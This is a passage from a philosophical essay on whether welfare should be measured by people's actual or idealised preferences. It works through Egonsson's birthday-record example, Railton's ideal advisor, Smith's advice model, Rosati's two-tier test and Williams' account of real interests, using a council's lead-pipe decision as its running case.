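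A defender of idealised preferences could object that the classical record doesn't satisfy the daughter's idealised preference. If she knew classical music, she would want to hear it, and she won't hear a record that nobody plays. You could play Schubert at dinner instead, but she probably wouldn't have the deep experiences that made the music preferable, because she wouldn't listen properly. To give her what her informed self would want, you would also have to give her the taste for it, and then she would actually hold the preference.

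This protest is fair, and it limits what the example proves. People benefit from music, food and friendship largely by enjoying them and taking an interest in them, so someone who does not want them often cannot get them in a form worth having. But new pipes that supply clean water protect a man from lead just as well if he thinks lead is harmless.

He probably wants to be healthy already, and that actual preference explains the benefit just as well as his informed self's preference for the pipes does. To test whether satisfying an idealised preference can benefit someone by itself, we need a person who gets the thing preferred, does not want it, and gains nothing from it in any other way. If the daughter's informed self would want her merely to own the classical record, she is such a person, and having the record on her shelf seems to do her no good.

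### Counting only intrinsic preferences

Egonsson considers avoiding the problem by counting only intrinsic preferences. An intrinsic preference is for something because of its own qualities, whereas an instrumental preference is for something as a means to something else. The daughter wants the record as a means to enjoyable experiences, so on this proposal you should buy whichever record will in fact give her more of them. That is the hard rock record, since it is the only one she will play. She is not disappointed, and the demand for full information is superfluous, because what matters is that people get what they want for its own sake.

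Egonsson thinks this fails because intrinsic preferences can also rest on mistakes. He imagines hearing beauty in a piece of music that he thinks Schubert wrote, then no longer hearing it once he learns that a computer program composed the piece. His preference was intrinsic, because he valued the piece for its own qualities and not as a means of admiring Schubert. But those qualities gave him a reason to find it beautiful only while he believed Schubert wrote it. He distinguishes this from a case in which prejudice against computer music keeps him from listening carefully enough to hear the beauty, so that a belief only stops an intrinsic preference from forming.

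Egonsson then changes the story. Your daughter has been abroad for a long time and has lost touch with her friends' tastes. Her intrinsic preference for the sound of hard rock depends partly on her belief that it is still in fashion. You have heard, and believe, that all her old friends now love classical music, but she does not believe it. Her intrinsic preference is now irrational, and you face the same choice as before. If you ignore the preference, you will disappoint her, and you still cannot get her to listen to the classical record. Egonsson also argues that the difficulty can return even if we ask what her informed self would want for her as she is.

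His argument succeeds against anyone who counts only intrinsic preferences and still wants to correct them, but not against someone who counts them as they are. That person can say that the daughter likes the sound of hard rock, partly because of a mistake about fashion, and will still enjoy the record. The same goes for the music lover with the false Schubert. The deception may frustrate a separate wish not to be fooled about what he is hearing, but that wish is another actual preference. Egonsson has shown that avoiding the argument requires giving up correction altogether.

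### Doing without correction

Heathwood does give it up. He counts only intrinsic desires, which he calls basic, whether or not they rest on error. He also requires the desire and its object to exist at the same time. If I want fame today and become famous tomorrow, when I no longer want it, my desire for fame was never satisfied in his sense. On this theory, the unwanted classical record never benefits the daughter, while the hard rock record benefits her for as long as she wants to hear it.

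Heathwood defends a similar verdict with a story about twins in a dentist's waiting room. One relishes the background music, while the other listens to Mozart's Piano Concerto No. 23 on headphones. Their desires to hear their music are equally strong, and they enjoy it equally. Heathwood grants that the first twin may lack taste, but sees no reason to call him worse off than his brother during that hour.

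Heathwood can still explain why parents encourage their children to like better music. People may tire of background music sooner and be left with nothing they want to hear, and their desires for great music may be stronger, so that satisfying them adds more to welfare. He adds that this depends on circumstances, since someone who will never be able to afford concert tickets may be better off with simpler tastes. This gives the natural answer in Egonsson's example, which is that the daughter might gain a great deal from learning to love Schubert but gains nothing from a record she will not play.

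The philosopher Eden Lin has also argued that correction is unnecessary. Subjectivists about welfare hold that how well people are doing depends entirely on whether they get what they favour. In a 2019 paper, which Lin (2021) summarises in *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin argues that subjectivists need not count the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed and rational, though they may idealise if they have some other reason to. Lin's argument still matters to Williams' objection, because Harsanyi and Hare write as if a theory that counted uncorrected wants would be plainly unacceptable. Lin rejects subjectivism because of what it implies about the welfare of newborn infants, and is inclined to accept an objective list theory on which getting what one wants is one good among several.

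Actual-desire theorists deal well with people who want the wrong thing. The thirsty walker, the dental patient and the daughter all have other wants, present or future, that explain what is good for them. These theorists have more difficulty with people who fail to want the right thing. Murphy (1999) tries to accommodate this separate kind of mistake, too, within a theory of uncorrected desires. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the example of Cathy, who does not want a cat because she falsely believes she is allergic to them. Without that belief, she would very much like one. It seems that a cat would make her life better, even though she has no desire for one.

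### Preferences people would come to have

Our reaction to Cathy's case depends on what we imagine happening next. Suppose a friend leaves a cat with her. She may notice that she isn't sneezing and become devoted to it. Or she may go on believing in her allergy, shut the cat in the kitchen and wait impatiently for her friend to collect it. Her informed preference is the same either way, but the cat seems to benefit her only if she comes to want it.

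Parfit has a principle that fits this. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing what both would be like. Whichever he chooses, he will be glad of his choice. If we counted only the preferences he ends up with, whichever evening he chose would count as the better one. So he also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party (say, strength 2) but very glad to have stayed at home (say, strength 8), then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. In general, the best alternative is the one in which he would have the strongest desires fulfilled.

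Like Harsanyi, Parfit counts hypothetical preferences, but in his comparison the person would have the preference in the situation that satisfies it. Harsanyi takes a preference the person would have if informed and satisfies it in the actual situation, where the person is not informed. Parfit's comparison counts the cat if Cathy would come to love it, but does not count the record, because the daughter would not want it even if you bought it. Parfit also considers what people would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts, but his comparison between alternatives does not require this.

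James Griffin imposed nearly the same condition on a theory of informed desire. In *Well-Being* (1986), he found the objection to counting actual desires "overwhelming", as Heathwood reports, and instead counted desires that people form by appreciating the nature of what they desire. But he saw that getting the things he would want after a complete education of his desires might leave him no better off, because he might need the education to get anything out of them. For example, serving him caviar now would not benefit him unless it was part of a plan to train his palate. He concluded that welfare must at least depend on desires that people have at the time those desires are satisfied. He allowed some leeway, since people can be delighted by something they had never wanted because they had never heard of it.

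Griffin therefore requires more than Fumagalli, who requires only that people be *able* to form the informed preference. The daughter is able to form a taste for Schubert, and Egonsson thinks she would succeed if she only wanted to. Read literally, Fumagalli's definition could imply that the classical record benefits her, whereas Griffin's does not. If the complaint about the missing preference is right, an informed-preference theorist should add Griffin's condition. The theorist would then use information to decide which of a person's preferences count, and would not treat satisfying a preference that never arises as a benefit.

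Parfit's way of comparing alternatives also helps with people who have adapted to oppression. While they live under the regime, they have no desire for freedom. But if they became free and came to value their freedom, they would have something they strongly wanted, and an actual-desire theorist could say that freedom made them better off. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that we should not use idealised conditions to erase or replace adaptive preferences, even though oppression is one of the main reasons people give for idealising. Whether actual desires are enough depends on how people respond to their freedom. Some might still wish for their old lives and want nothing that freedom made possible. An actual-desire theorist must then say that freedom has not benefited them, which many people will find hard to believe.

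A theorist who relies on the wants people would come to have must also address wants that other people create. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. You mildly regret being addicted. Suppose the morning desire has strength 10 and the daily regret strength 2. If we add satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, the addiction gives you 10 − 2 = 8 every day, so it appears to benefit you. Parfit thinks it plainly does not. A council could make the same mistake if it ran a campaign that made residents crave new pipes, then counted satisfying that craving as a benefit to them.

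Heathwood's 2005 paper sets aside the case of the addict whose morning cravings are satisfied by injections. Parfit responds to it by counting only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life, or a large part of it, as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, and you would still prefer this after the injections began. The morning cravings do not count separately, because you took them into account in forming that preference. This excludes some of your actual desires without adding any you lack. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) also excludes some, because it counts only genuine attraction to something and not the mere disposition to try to get it. A resident who signs a petition for new pipes just to please her neighbours has only the disposition, so getting the pipes does not benefit her in the way that getting something she is drawn to would.

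On any of these views, satisfying the council's idealised preference benefits only those residents who come to have it. Some may read about lead after the work is finished and be glad of the pipes. A mother who never believes the evidence gains nothing from that preference, though the pipes may still protect her own health, which she wants. She also wants her children to be healthy, but on the Success Theory that wish might not make the pipes good for her, since it is about their lives. The pipes are still good for the children, whatever their mother believes about lead.

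## What an informed self would want for the uninformed self

A council that relies on idealised preferences can ask what residents' informed selves would choose *for them*, knowing that they are uninformed and may never be informed, rather than what residents would choose for themselves if they were informed. An informed self acting as this kind of advisor would know about a resident's lasting disbelief as well as about lead. Philosophers who identify a person's good with what this advisor would want for them hold an ideal advisor account. This account is the best reply to Williams from theorists who still want to correct preferences, and its supporters adopted it partly to avoid a fault that affects many definitions of the form "what someone would want if".

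### The conditional fallacy

The conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope named in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978), is the mistake of defining a fact by what would hold under some condition when meeting that condition would change the fact. Suppose we defined a woman as asleep if she would say so when someone woke her and asked. Waking her would change whether she is asleep, and she would truthfully say that she was awake, so by this definition nobody is ever asleep.

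The fallacy also occurs outside ethics. Some philosophers define a true statement as one that rational enquirers would believe if they were suitably informed. Moretti and Girard, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, discuss the charge that this definition has odd consequences, such as implying that a rational enquirer must exist. No well-informed rational enquirer would believe the statement that no rational enquirers exist, since her own existence would refute it. By the definition, then, the statement could not be true even of a universe that contained only rock.

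In the theory of welfare, the fallacy leads to absurd results about learning. Suppose that what is good for you is whatever you would want for yourself if you knew everything. Peter Railton (1986) points out in *Moral Realism* that a person who knew everything would not want more information, because there would be none left to get. It would follow that learning does ignorant people no good. But the same person might well want to learn more if he were put back in his ignorant self's place.

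Egonsson links Shope's fallacy with the objection that Sen and Williams raised, and his story of the classical record has the same structure. A thorough musical education would change what the daughter enjoys, so what she would want after it is a poor guide to what you should buy her if she hasn't had one. The two problems are still distinct, because the fallacy is a fault in a definition, which a better definition may remove, while Williams was also concerned that real people might stay discontented. A new definition doesn't make anyone happier unless it leads to different decisions.

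### Railton's advisor

Railton starts with a person, A, whose desires may reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. He imagines giving A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. He calls the result A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's condition and circumstances. His answer reveals A's objective interests, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of them.

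Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk to settle his stomach. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what will happen to Lonnie without them. Knowing all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. We learn nothing useful by asking what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself.

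Like Harsanyi, Railton holds that something can be in a person's interest even if they do not want it. He thinks that if someone became vividly convinced that their informed self would not want them to want something, they would usually feel this as a reason not to pursue it, though he admits that the desire might survive. His definition does not require Lonnie to become convinced of this.

The advisor's own condition can still distort the advice. Critics have imagined a man whose strongest desire is to die rather than ever become less intelligent than he was before. He has suffered no decline, so this desire gives him no reason to die. But if A+ keeps the desire and imagines being in A's position, he is imagining a terrible decline from unlimited intelligence, and he would want to die. This is the conditional fallacy again, because making the man better informed has created the loss he dreads.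 Railton foresees the general danger that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with his own situation. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences. He thinks we need a theory of such disturbances, and should be cautious about attributing interests to people until we have one.

### The angry squash player

Michael Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) draws the distinction behind ideal advisor accounts most clearly, although it is about reasons for action, not welfare. Egonsson, who applies the distinction to preferences, explains that Smith imagines a woman in two possible worlds. In the evaluated world she is as she actually is, and in the evaluating world she is fully rational. On the example model, she should do what her rational self would want to do in the evaluating world. On the advice model, she should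 do what her rational self would want her to do in the evaluated world, given her actual failings.

In Smith's case, a man has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent over the head with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over, shake hands and congratulate the winner. On the example model, that is what he should do. But he is not calm, so getting within reach of his opponent would be risky. On the advice model, he should smile politely and leave the court as quickly as possible, because this is the only way he can control his feelings. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, writes that my better self stays calm in situations that make me tense, so I may be incapable of doing what he would do.

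Not everyone accepts that the case refutes the example model. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that its supporters can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. He adds that Smith set out to connect reasons with motivation, which is different from connecting them with advice. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the advice model against this objection. The dispute matters less for a theory of welfare, because a parent or a council can act on good advice about a person even if the advice would never motivate that person.

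Egonsson observes that the classic definitions of idealised preference, including Harsanyi's, resemble the example model because they refer only to what people would want if they were informed.

### Advice for a town that stays unpersuaded

An example shows the difference this makes. The council can either replace all the lead pipes, or add phosphate to the water and spend the money it saves on a small swimming pool. Phosphate coats the inside of the pipes, so less lead dissolves. The invented figures below show how each plan affects one resident, depending on whether she ever accepts the evidence about lead.

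| | New pipes | Phosphate and small pool |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 9 | 6 |
| Swimming | 0 | 2 |
| Resentment if she accepts the evidence | 0 | 0 |
| Resentment if she never accepts it | −4 | 0 |
| Total if she accepts the evidence | 9 | 8 |
| Total if she never accepts it | 5 | 8 |

On the example model, the council asks what the resident would choose for herself if she were informed. She would understand why the street had to be dug up and would not resent it, so she would choose to have the pipes replaced, by 9 to 8. The council therefore replaces them, even if the actual resident will never accept the evidence.

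An advisor begins with the same medical facts, but she also knows that the resident will go on believing that lead is harmless. She therefore works out how the resident will live with each plan. With new pipes, the resident gets the most protection but spends years complaining about the waste of money. With phosphate, the resident gets less protection, hardly notices the treatment and goes swimming. The advisor compares 5 for the pipes with 8 for phosphate and the pool, and recommends the second plan.

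The advisor would not always defer to the resident's error. If the health benefit of new pipes were 13 instead of 9, subtracting 4 for the resident's resentment would leave 13 − 4 = 9, and she would recommend them. Her advice can therefore leave people discontented, even though she counts their discontent as a loss.

A utilitarian who counts only idealised preferences can dismiss residents' resentment on the grounds that they would not feel it if they were informed. An advisor cannot use this excuse, because she is choosing for her actual self, who will feel the resentment. She might still ignore it if she did not care how her actual self felt.

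### Advisors who would rather we went without

Egonsson doubts that we can count on the advisor to be kind. In his earlier example of the daughter who loves hard rock, her informed self knows what it is like to hear Schubert's string quartets with a perfectly trained ear. The informed self may think so little of hard rock that she would rather her actual self had no musical pleasure at all than took pleasure in it. She would then advise against buying the hard rock record, and the daughter would be disappointed because of a judgement that means nothing to her.

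Egonsson admits that most of us would not be so hard on our younger selves. We see the bad music of our youth as a stage we had to go through, and we stay fond of it. But growing up changes us much less than full information would. Some people say they would rather be bored than watch bad television. The daughter may be like this, already preferring silence to Schubert even when Schubert would help to pass the time. Becoming rational would make her calmer, but it wouldn't necessarily remove this trait, and her informed self might then prefer silence to hard rock. Egonsson calls this a mild form of elitism because the verdict comes from a version of the daughter and not from a separate elite, though he still asks how close that version is to the daughter herself.

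Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards people means trying to promote their well-being, which the account is supposed to define. Nor can we assume goodwill just because the advisor and the actual self are in some sense the same person. When John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals, not about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an informed self might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. Shemmer concludes that such an informed self has a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer.

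Shemmer suggests a weaker requirement that does not mention well-being. Someone the actual self could reasonably trust must be able, at least in principle, to see why the advice is justified. Suppose my informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence allows but does not require. He may want me to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for me to do so just because he wants it. The advice in the lead-pipe case meets the requirement, since the resident's own doctor could follow the evidence even if the resident never will. But Shemmer argues that the only coherent version of Railton's account still fails to match our ordinary idea of well-being.

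The charge of circularity is serious for Railton, who wants to say what a person's good consists in. It is less serious for a council that already has some idea of what makes residents' lives go well and imagines a kind, knowledgeable advisor to help it think about a hard case. But that council would be relying on its own idea of welfare, so it could not claim to have derived that idea from the advisor's preferences.

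Egonsson also considers a kinder advisor, who would rather the daughter enjoyed hard rock than nothing. This advisor would still most like her to train her ear and come to love classical music. The advisor has good reason to think this will not happen, but people can want things they do not expect to get. So the preference the advisor wants the daughter to have is again one she will never have.

This is a fair objection to Railton's wording, since he asks what A+ would want A *to want*. It is easier to answer if we ask the advisor only about the options someone actually has. You cannot give your daughter a new taste, but you can give her the hard rock record, the classical record or nothing. An advisor who cares about her enjoyment will rank the hard rock record first, whatever else she might wish for.

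Egonsson wonders whether even a fully informed self could know what the daughter will do, but the advisor can use probabilities. Suppose the hard rock record is certain to be worth 4 to the daughter, while the classical record would be worth 40 if she came to love it and nothing otherwise. If the chance of her loving it is one in twenty, its expected value is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, so hard rock is still the better present. If the chance is one in five, its expected value is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, and the classical record is better.

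Finally, the daughter will not ask for advice or listen to it, and Egonsson asks what a rational person would say to someone like that. Imagining what the advisor would say if she did ask brings back the original problem. A daughter who really wanted advice about music could probably change her taste, so the natural advice would be to give up hard rock, and that advice would suit a more receptive person than the actual daughter. It would be better to advise whoever is buying her birthday present. Smith's squash player can take his advisor's advice himself, but the advisors of the daughter and the unpersuaded resident can only usefully advise the parent and the council.

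### Rosati's two-tier test

If people do not care what their informed selves think, it is hard to see what authority those selves have over them. Railton himself wrote that it would be an "intolerably alienated" conception of someone's good if it could completely fail to engage him. Connie Rosati tried to prevent this in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Internalists about welfare hold that nothing can be good for a person unless it is connected with something in that person's psychology, such as what they are able to care about. On Rosati's two-tier internalism, which Egonsson sets out, something can be good for a woman only if it meets two conditions:

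1. If she were in certain circumstances, C, and considered her actual self's situation as someone about to enter it, she would care about the thing for her actual self's sake.
2. Circumstances C are such that what she would care about there also matters to her when she is in ordinarily optimal circumstances.

If C means being fully informed and rational, the first condition describes an advisor much like Smith's. The second lets the woman reject an advisor whose views would mean nothing to her, if she is in a fit state to judge. Ordinarily optimal circumstances are those we already expect people to be in when they judge their own good. They are awake, not drugged or hypnotised, thinking clearly, and not overlooking information that is easy to get.

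Egonsson replies with another version of the birthday example. The daughter now belongs to a group of friends who listen only to hard rock, and she likes it partly because of group pressure and something close to indoctrination. He therefore takes her not to be in ordinarily optimal circumstances. Suppose her informed self would rather she were disappointed than listened to hard rock, and that this preference would matter to her if she were free of the group's influence, though it does not matter to her now. Her informed self's advice then passes Rosati's test. If you follow it, you disappoint your actual daughter because of two hypothetical people who are not her, the informed daughter and the daughter free of the group's influence.

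Williams' example raises the same difficulty. If the council has put a clear leaflet about lead through every door, a resident who pays no attention to it is overlooking easily available information. She is therefore not in ordinarily optimal circumstances, and her indifference to the advice does not count against it. The test protects people whose errors are hard to avoid much better than those who stubbornly keep errors they could easily correct. Williams was concerned with anyone whose errors last. Egonsson concludes that the problem of hypothetical preferences may be smaller for Smith than for the classic theorists, and smaller still for Rosati, but that neither has fully solved it.

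In *Internalism and Prudential Value*, Hawkins (2019) proposes an alternative that depends less on hypothetical people. She distinguishes the goods a person has now from those they could come to have. Samia, for example, writes for a newspaper, but writing gives her no pleasure and makes her unhappy, and she sees no value in it. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia now. Hawkins therefore holds that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if they respond positively to it then or have a continuing attitude of valuing it. If the person is unaware of it, it must be something they would respond to positively if they were aware.

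Hawkins does not apply this condition to choices. A choice is good because of what it leads to, and the best choice for someone may be one that they do not recognise as good at all. This explains our different reactions to the pipes and the record. The pipes lead to good health, which the unpersuaded resident enjoys, whereas the record leads to nothing that the daughter will ever respond to. But on this view, the council benefits the resident through things she does respond to, and never just by giving her what her informed self would want.

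### Could anyone be fully informed?

Several philosophers have doubted whether a fully informed advisor is possible. To compare all the lives open to you, the advisor would have to know what living each one would be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his 1994 argument about first kisses. You could have had your first kiss with any of several people, but an advisor who has experienced many of these kisses can no longer experience another as a first kiss. According to Shemmer, Sobel and Rosati both argue that full information would require someone to occupy conflicting points of view at once.

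Railton offers a partial defence. We often know how a person's desires would change if they learned one more fact, as when Lonnie learns what milk will do to him. Railton suggests we might extend such judgements one fact at a time until we reach A+. He says this would work only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, and with first kisses it clearly does.

Other critics doubt the advisor's authority. Don Loeb argued in 1995 that a fully informed counterpart would be so unlike the actual person that its motivations hardly seem relevant to that person's good. Rosati argued the same year that people might not recognise such a counterpart's judgements as authoritative. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. We learn little about a good life for the labourer from his informed self's wish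 to tackle a hard problem. An ideal advisor theorist can avoid that result by asking what the mathematician would want for the labourer, but the mathematician may still find it hard to care about the pleasures of a life so unlike his own.

Fumagalli treats such objections as directed at ideal preferences, not informed ones. An advisor on lead pipes needs to know some chemistry and medicine and a good deal about the residents, but does not need to have lived every possible life. Relying only on informed preferences is sensible, but it does not answer Williams, whose objection also applies to mild corrections of people's preferences.

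### Why idealise?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what reason subjectivists, who hold that people's desires determine what is good for them, could have for turning to idealised desires. He compares idealising with charging a watch's battery. Charging it makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks that time more reliably. But if the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and this reason to charge it would disappear. Similarly, if desires make things good, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first. If informed desires merely track what is good, there is a reason to improve them, but something other than desire makes things good. Sobel sets out this argument and replies to it.

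Subjectivists could reply that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch thinks this is not enough, because many theories could be made to fit our judgements about cases, and correcting desires just to get the right answers is ad hoc. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value. Sobel points out that this is a large exception, since many leading defenders of idealisation, including Railton and Brandt, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

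Sobel also gives a reason for idealising that he thinks Enoch overlooked, which is that people need an accurate idea of what they are choosing. A tester who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best might have them cleanse their palate between tastes, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. The tester does not need to know the answer beforehand or believe that one flavour is objectively best. These precautions only ensure that the person is reacting to the ice cream itself. Accurate information does the same for other choices. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Sobel would say that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in this sense does not want it as it really would be.

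Enoch believes that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because these connect a person's good with the person as they are. Sobel answers that we do not usually feel alienated from something good just because we did not know we would like it. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd for them to refuse to ask because any desire they formed after hearing the answer would not really be theirs.

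Sobel's argument gives subjectivists a good reason to discount desires that rest on mistakes. The resident who ranks the pool above new pipes imagines that the pipes are a useless building project. Her ranking is not a response to the real options, so the council has some reason to disregard it. But she is not mistaken about what swimming is like, so her wish to swim should still count.

It is harder to use Sobel's argument to justify counting desires that people lack. He says that butter pecan ice cream suits him if he would like it on trying it, even though he has no desire for it now. That seems right, but he would like the ice cream once he had it, as Cathy might come to love the cat. The daughter will not come to like the classical record, so an accurate forecast of what owning it would be like for her, given the tastes she will actually have, is that it would sit on the shelf. If idealising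 is meant to give people an accurate forecast, then the forecast should include their lasting errors and how they will feel, as it does on the advice model.

### The facts behind the advice

Railton has an answer to the complaint that the council serves a preference nobody holds. In his view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him and his surroundings, including his dehydration, the effects of different drinks, and the tastes he has or could acquire. Lonnie-Plus would want him to have clear liquids because of these facts, but that wish isn't what makes them good for him. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has one chance in five of decaying at a certain rate. The physics explains the judgement, not the other way round. Railton even suggests that we could do without the imaginary advisor if we had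 a general theory of how people's desires vary with their beliefs.

On this view, it does not matter that nobody holds the advisor's preference, just as the facts about the uranium do not depend on whether anyone has done the calculation. The council can say that it is protecting the resident from lead, which would harm her whatever she believes. But the council has to rely on facts about what an option would do for her as she will actually be. The daughter would love Schubert if she trained her ear, but the classical record still does her no good. This restriction suits the advice model, but a theorist who follows the example model cannot accept it without giving up the model.

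Williams' objection therefore succeeds against a government that follows the example model, because that government may ignore discontent that people would not feel if they were informed. It is much weaker against a government that consults well-meaning advisors. That government counts the discontent and goes ahead only when it expects people to gain more than they lose, which is close to the condition Williams set for correcting a preference. But the complaint that he and Sen made in 1982 still applies. The resident never wanted the phosphate, so utilitarians have to defend it as good for her rather than as what she wants, and she may disagree that it is good for her.

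The advice model is also harder to follow in practice. To choose the pipes under the example model, the council needs to know what lead does and what informed people would prefer. Under the advice model, it must also predict who will never accept the evidence and how much they will resent the new pipes before it can choose between the pipes and the phosphate. With the figures above, new pipes are better for the resident if her resentment is less than 1, and phosphate is better if it is more.

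## Interests, reasons and Williams' own use of correction

A council that defends new pipes as good for a resident, whatever she wants, is making a claim about her interests, and Williams did not object to such claims. He thought that people can be wrong about what is in their interest and what they have reason to do, and that their acceptance of a government sometimes does nothing to justify it. In each case he asked what people would think under better conditions instead of relying on their actual attitudes, which looks much like the procedure he criticised. Either he held utilitarians to a standard he did not meet himself, or he was correcting people for a different purpose.

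### Interests and preferences

Just after the example of the administration, Williams distinguishes two concerns a government might have. If it is concerned with people's interests, correction is appropriate, because one of the basic facts about interests is that people can be mistaken about them. How far anyone has the right to act on the correction is a further question. If the government is concerned only with how much preference-satisfaction the world contains, it has to ask whether correcting a preference will create more utility in the long run. He adds that these two questions belong to different conceptions of politics.

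An official with the first concern asks what lead will do to the residents, while an official with the second adds up satisfied and frustrated preferences, including the wish for a swimming pool, and cares about the residents' mistake only if it affects the total.

Williams connects the confusion between these concerns with reduction, the utilitarian habit of treating interests as preferences. I can easily be wrong about whether a certain diet is in my interest, but I am seldom wrong about whether I prefer tea to coffee. A theorist who treats interests as preferences loses this room for error and has to restore it by correcting the preferences. On this diagnosis, what Harsanyi calls true preferences are in fact interests. Harsanyi could agree and reply that he was explaining what interests are, so Williams needs a different account of them.

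### Cyanide, Susan and the convert

Williams gives his account two chapters earlier, while discussing Aristotle. Aristotle believed that a virtuous life would be good for a badly brought-up man even if the man could never see this. Williams doubts that Aristotle proved it, but he accepts that something can be in a person's interest even if they never recognise it. In the same way, a man can be ill even if he is incurable and unable to understand the diagnosis.

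Followers of Hegel and Marx often wrote of people's "real interests", meaning what is good for them although they do not recognise it. The phrase became notorious as an excuse for coercion. Williams is also suspicious of these political uses but thinks some critics wrongly blame the notion itself. It may be in Robinson's real interest to stop drinking, whether or not anyone is entitled to stop him.

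In the simplest case, a man is about to drink what he takes to be medicine from his pharmacist, but it is cyanide. He is plainly mistaken about his interest, because he lacks a fact that would change what he wants, given the preferences he already has. Williams treats confused reasoning in the same way, though he warns that philosophers disagree about what counts as confused. Many hold that it is irrational to favour a satisfaction merely because it will come sooner, while others think that nearness in time is a proper consideration. A dental patient who prefers a painless afternoon to a sound tooth next year is confused on the first view but may not be on the second.

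Real interests become controversial when the problem lies in the desires a person deliberates from, or when the person will not believe something they rationally should. Williams' example is Susan, an adolescent who has just attempted suicide. She doesn't believe that things will look different in three months, or she doesn't care. People who keep her alive seem to act in her real interest, and if they are right, she may well acknowledge this in six months. The man with the cyanide only needs the facts, because he presumably wants to live. Susan does not want to live, and both this and her inability to see her interest are symptoms of the condition from which she will recover.

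Susan's later agreement would not settle the matter. Suppose a religious group brainwashes someone, who then identifies with the group and talks sincerely about his previous blindness. His approval does not show that brainwashing was good for him. Williams says the same difficulty arises with any psychological process that tends to generate belief in itself. A council campaign that made residents crave new pipes might have this defect too.

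He therefore restricts what later approval can prove. Suppose a person does not now acknowledge that a change would be in their interest, but comes to acknowledge it as a result of the change. This shows that the change really was in their interest only if two conditions hold:

1. The person originally suffered from some general incapacity, which the change removed or alleviated.
2. That incapacity explains the alteration in the person's outlook.

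The incapacity must be general, affecting more than the person's view of the recommended change. It must also be real, meaning that the person lacked an ability we expect people in that kind of culture to have as part of functioning effectively. Susan's despair probably meets both requirements, because someone in her state often cannot look forward to a meal or a friend's visit either, and most people can. The convert's only supposed failing, by contrast, was that he did not see the group's merits.

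Williams does not simply equate people's interests with normal functioning, because people can function without many things that are in their interest. A pay rise may be one example. But people do need the capacity to pursue some of the things that are in their interest.

### A theory of error

The test applies only to people whose outlook changes. If Susan survived but never stopped wishing she had died, we could not use the test to decide whether saving her was in her interest. The people in the administration example may never correct their errors, so the test might never apply to them.

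The test also depends on a view about how human beings ought to function. A member of the religious group could claim that unbelievers suffer from a general blindness to the sacred, which also makes them indifferent to prayer, ritual and holy places. To answer this, we have to reject the group's idea of a properly functioning human being, and the test gives us no way to do that. Williams noticed a similar difficulty in Aristotle. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, quotes Williams' remark that because Aristotle bases ethics on psychology, "his psychology is partly ethics". The difficulty is less serious in Susan's case, since people with very different ethical views can agree that severe depression is an incapacity.

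To keep the idea of real interests from becoming purely ideological, Williams demands a theory of error, a substantive account of how people may fail to recognise their real interests, since showing that they are wrong is not enough. Aristotle had the beginnings of such a theory, because he thought a bad upbringing gives people habits of pursuing the wrong pleasures. But he also thought human beings have an inner drive towards virtue, and he did not explain clearly enough how upbringing frustrates this drive while leaving virtue in the person's interest. In a commentary printed with the book, A. W. Moore explains that Aristotle needs to say something *about* people who are unmoved by ethical considerations, even though he has nothing to say *to* them.

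A theory of error can also explain why people cannot find the error for themselves. Williams compares real interests with dreaming. When we are awake, we can often discover our mistakes by investigating further and learn not to repeat them, but a dreamer cannot do this. A good account of what is wrong with the dreamer's situation explains why the dreamer cannot use that account. Similarly, an account of depression can explain why Susan dismisses the prediction that she will recover.

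The demand matters for the case of the lead pipes. A resident who has never heard that lead is harmful is like the man with the cyanide. But a resident who has read the evidence and still refuses to believe it has the kind of failing that Williams groups with Susan's. She may distrust everything the council says because it once lied to her about flooding, which explains her error but is hardly an incapacity. Or she may reject only the evidence about lead because she wants the pool, and then her error is not general. In either case, if she eventually came to believe the evidence and was grateful, her gratitude would not prove, by Williams' test, that replacing the pipes was in her interest. The council can avoid the test by pointing out that she already wants to be healthy and that lead damages her health.

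### Petrol and gin

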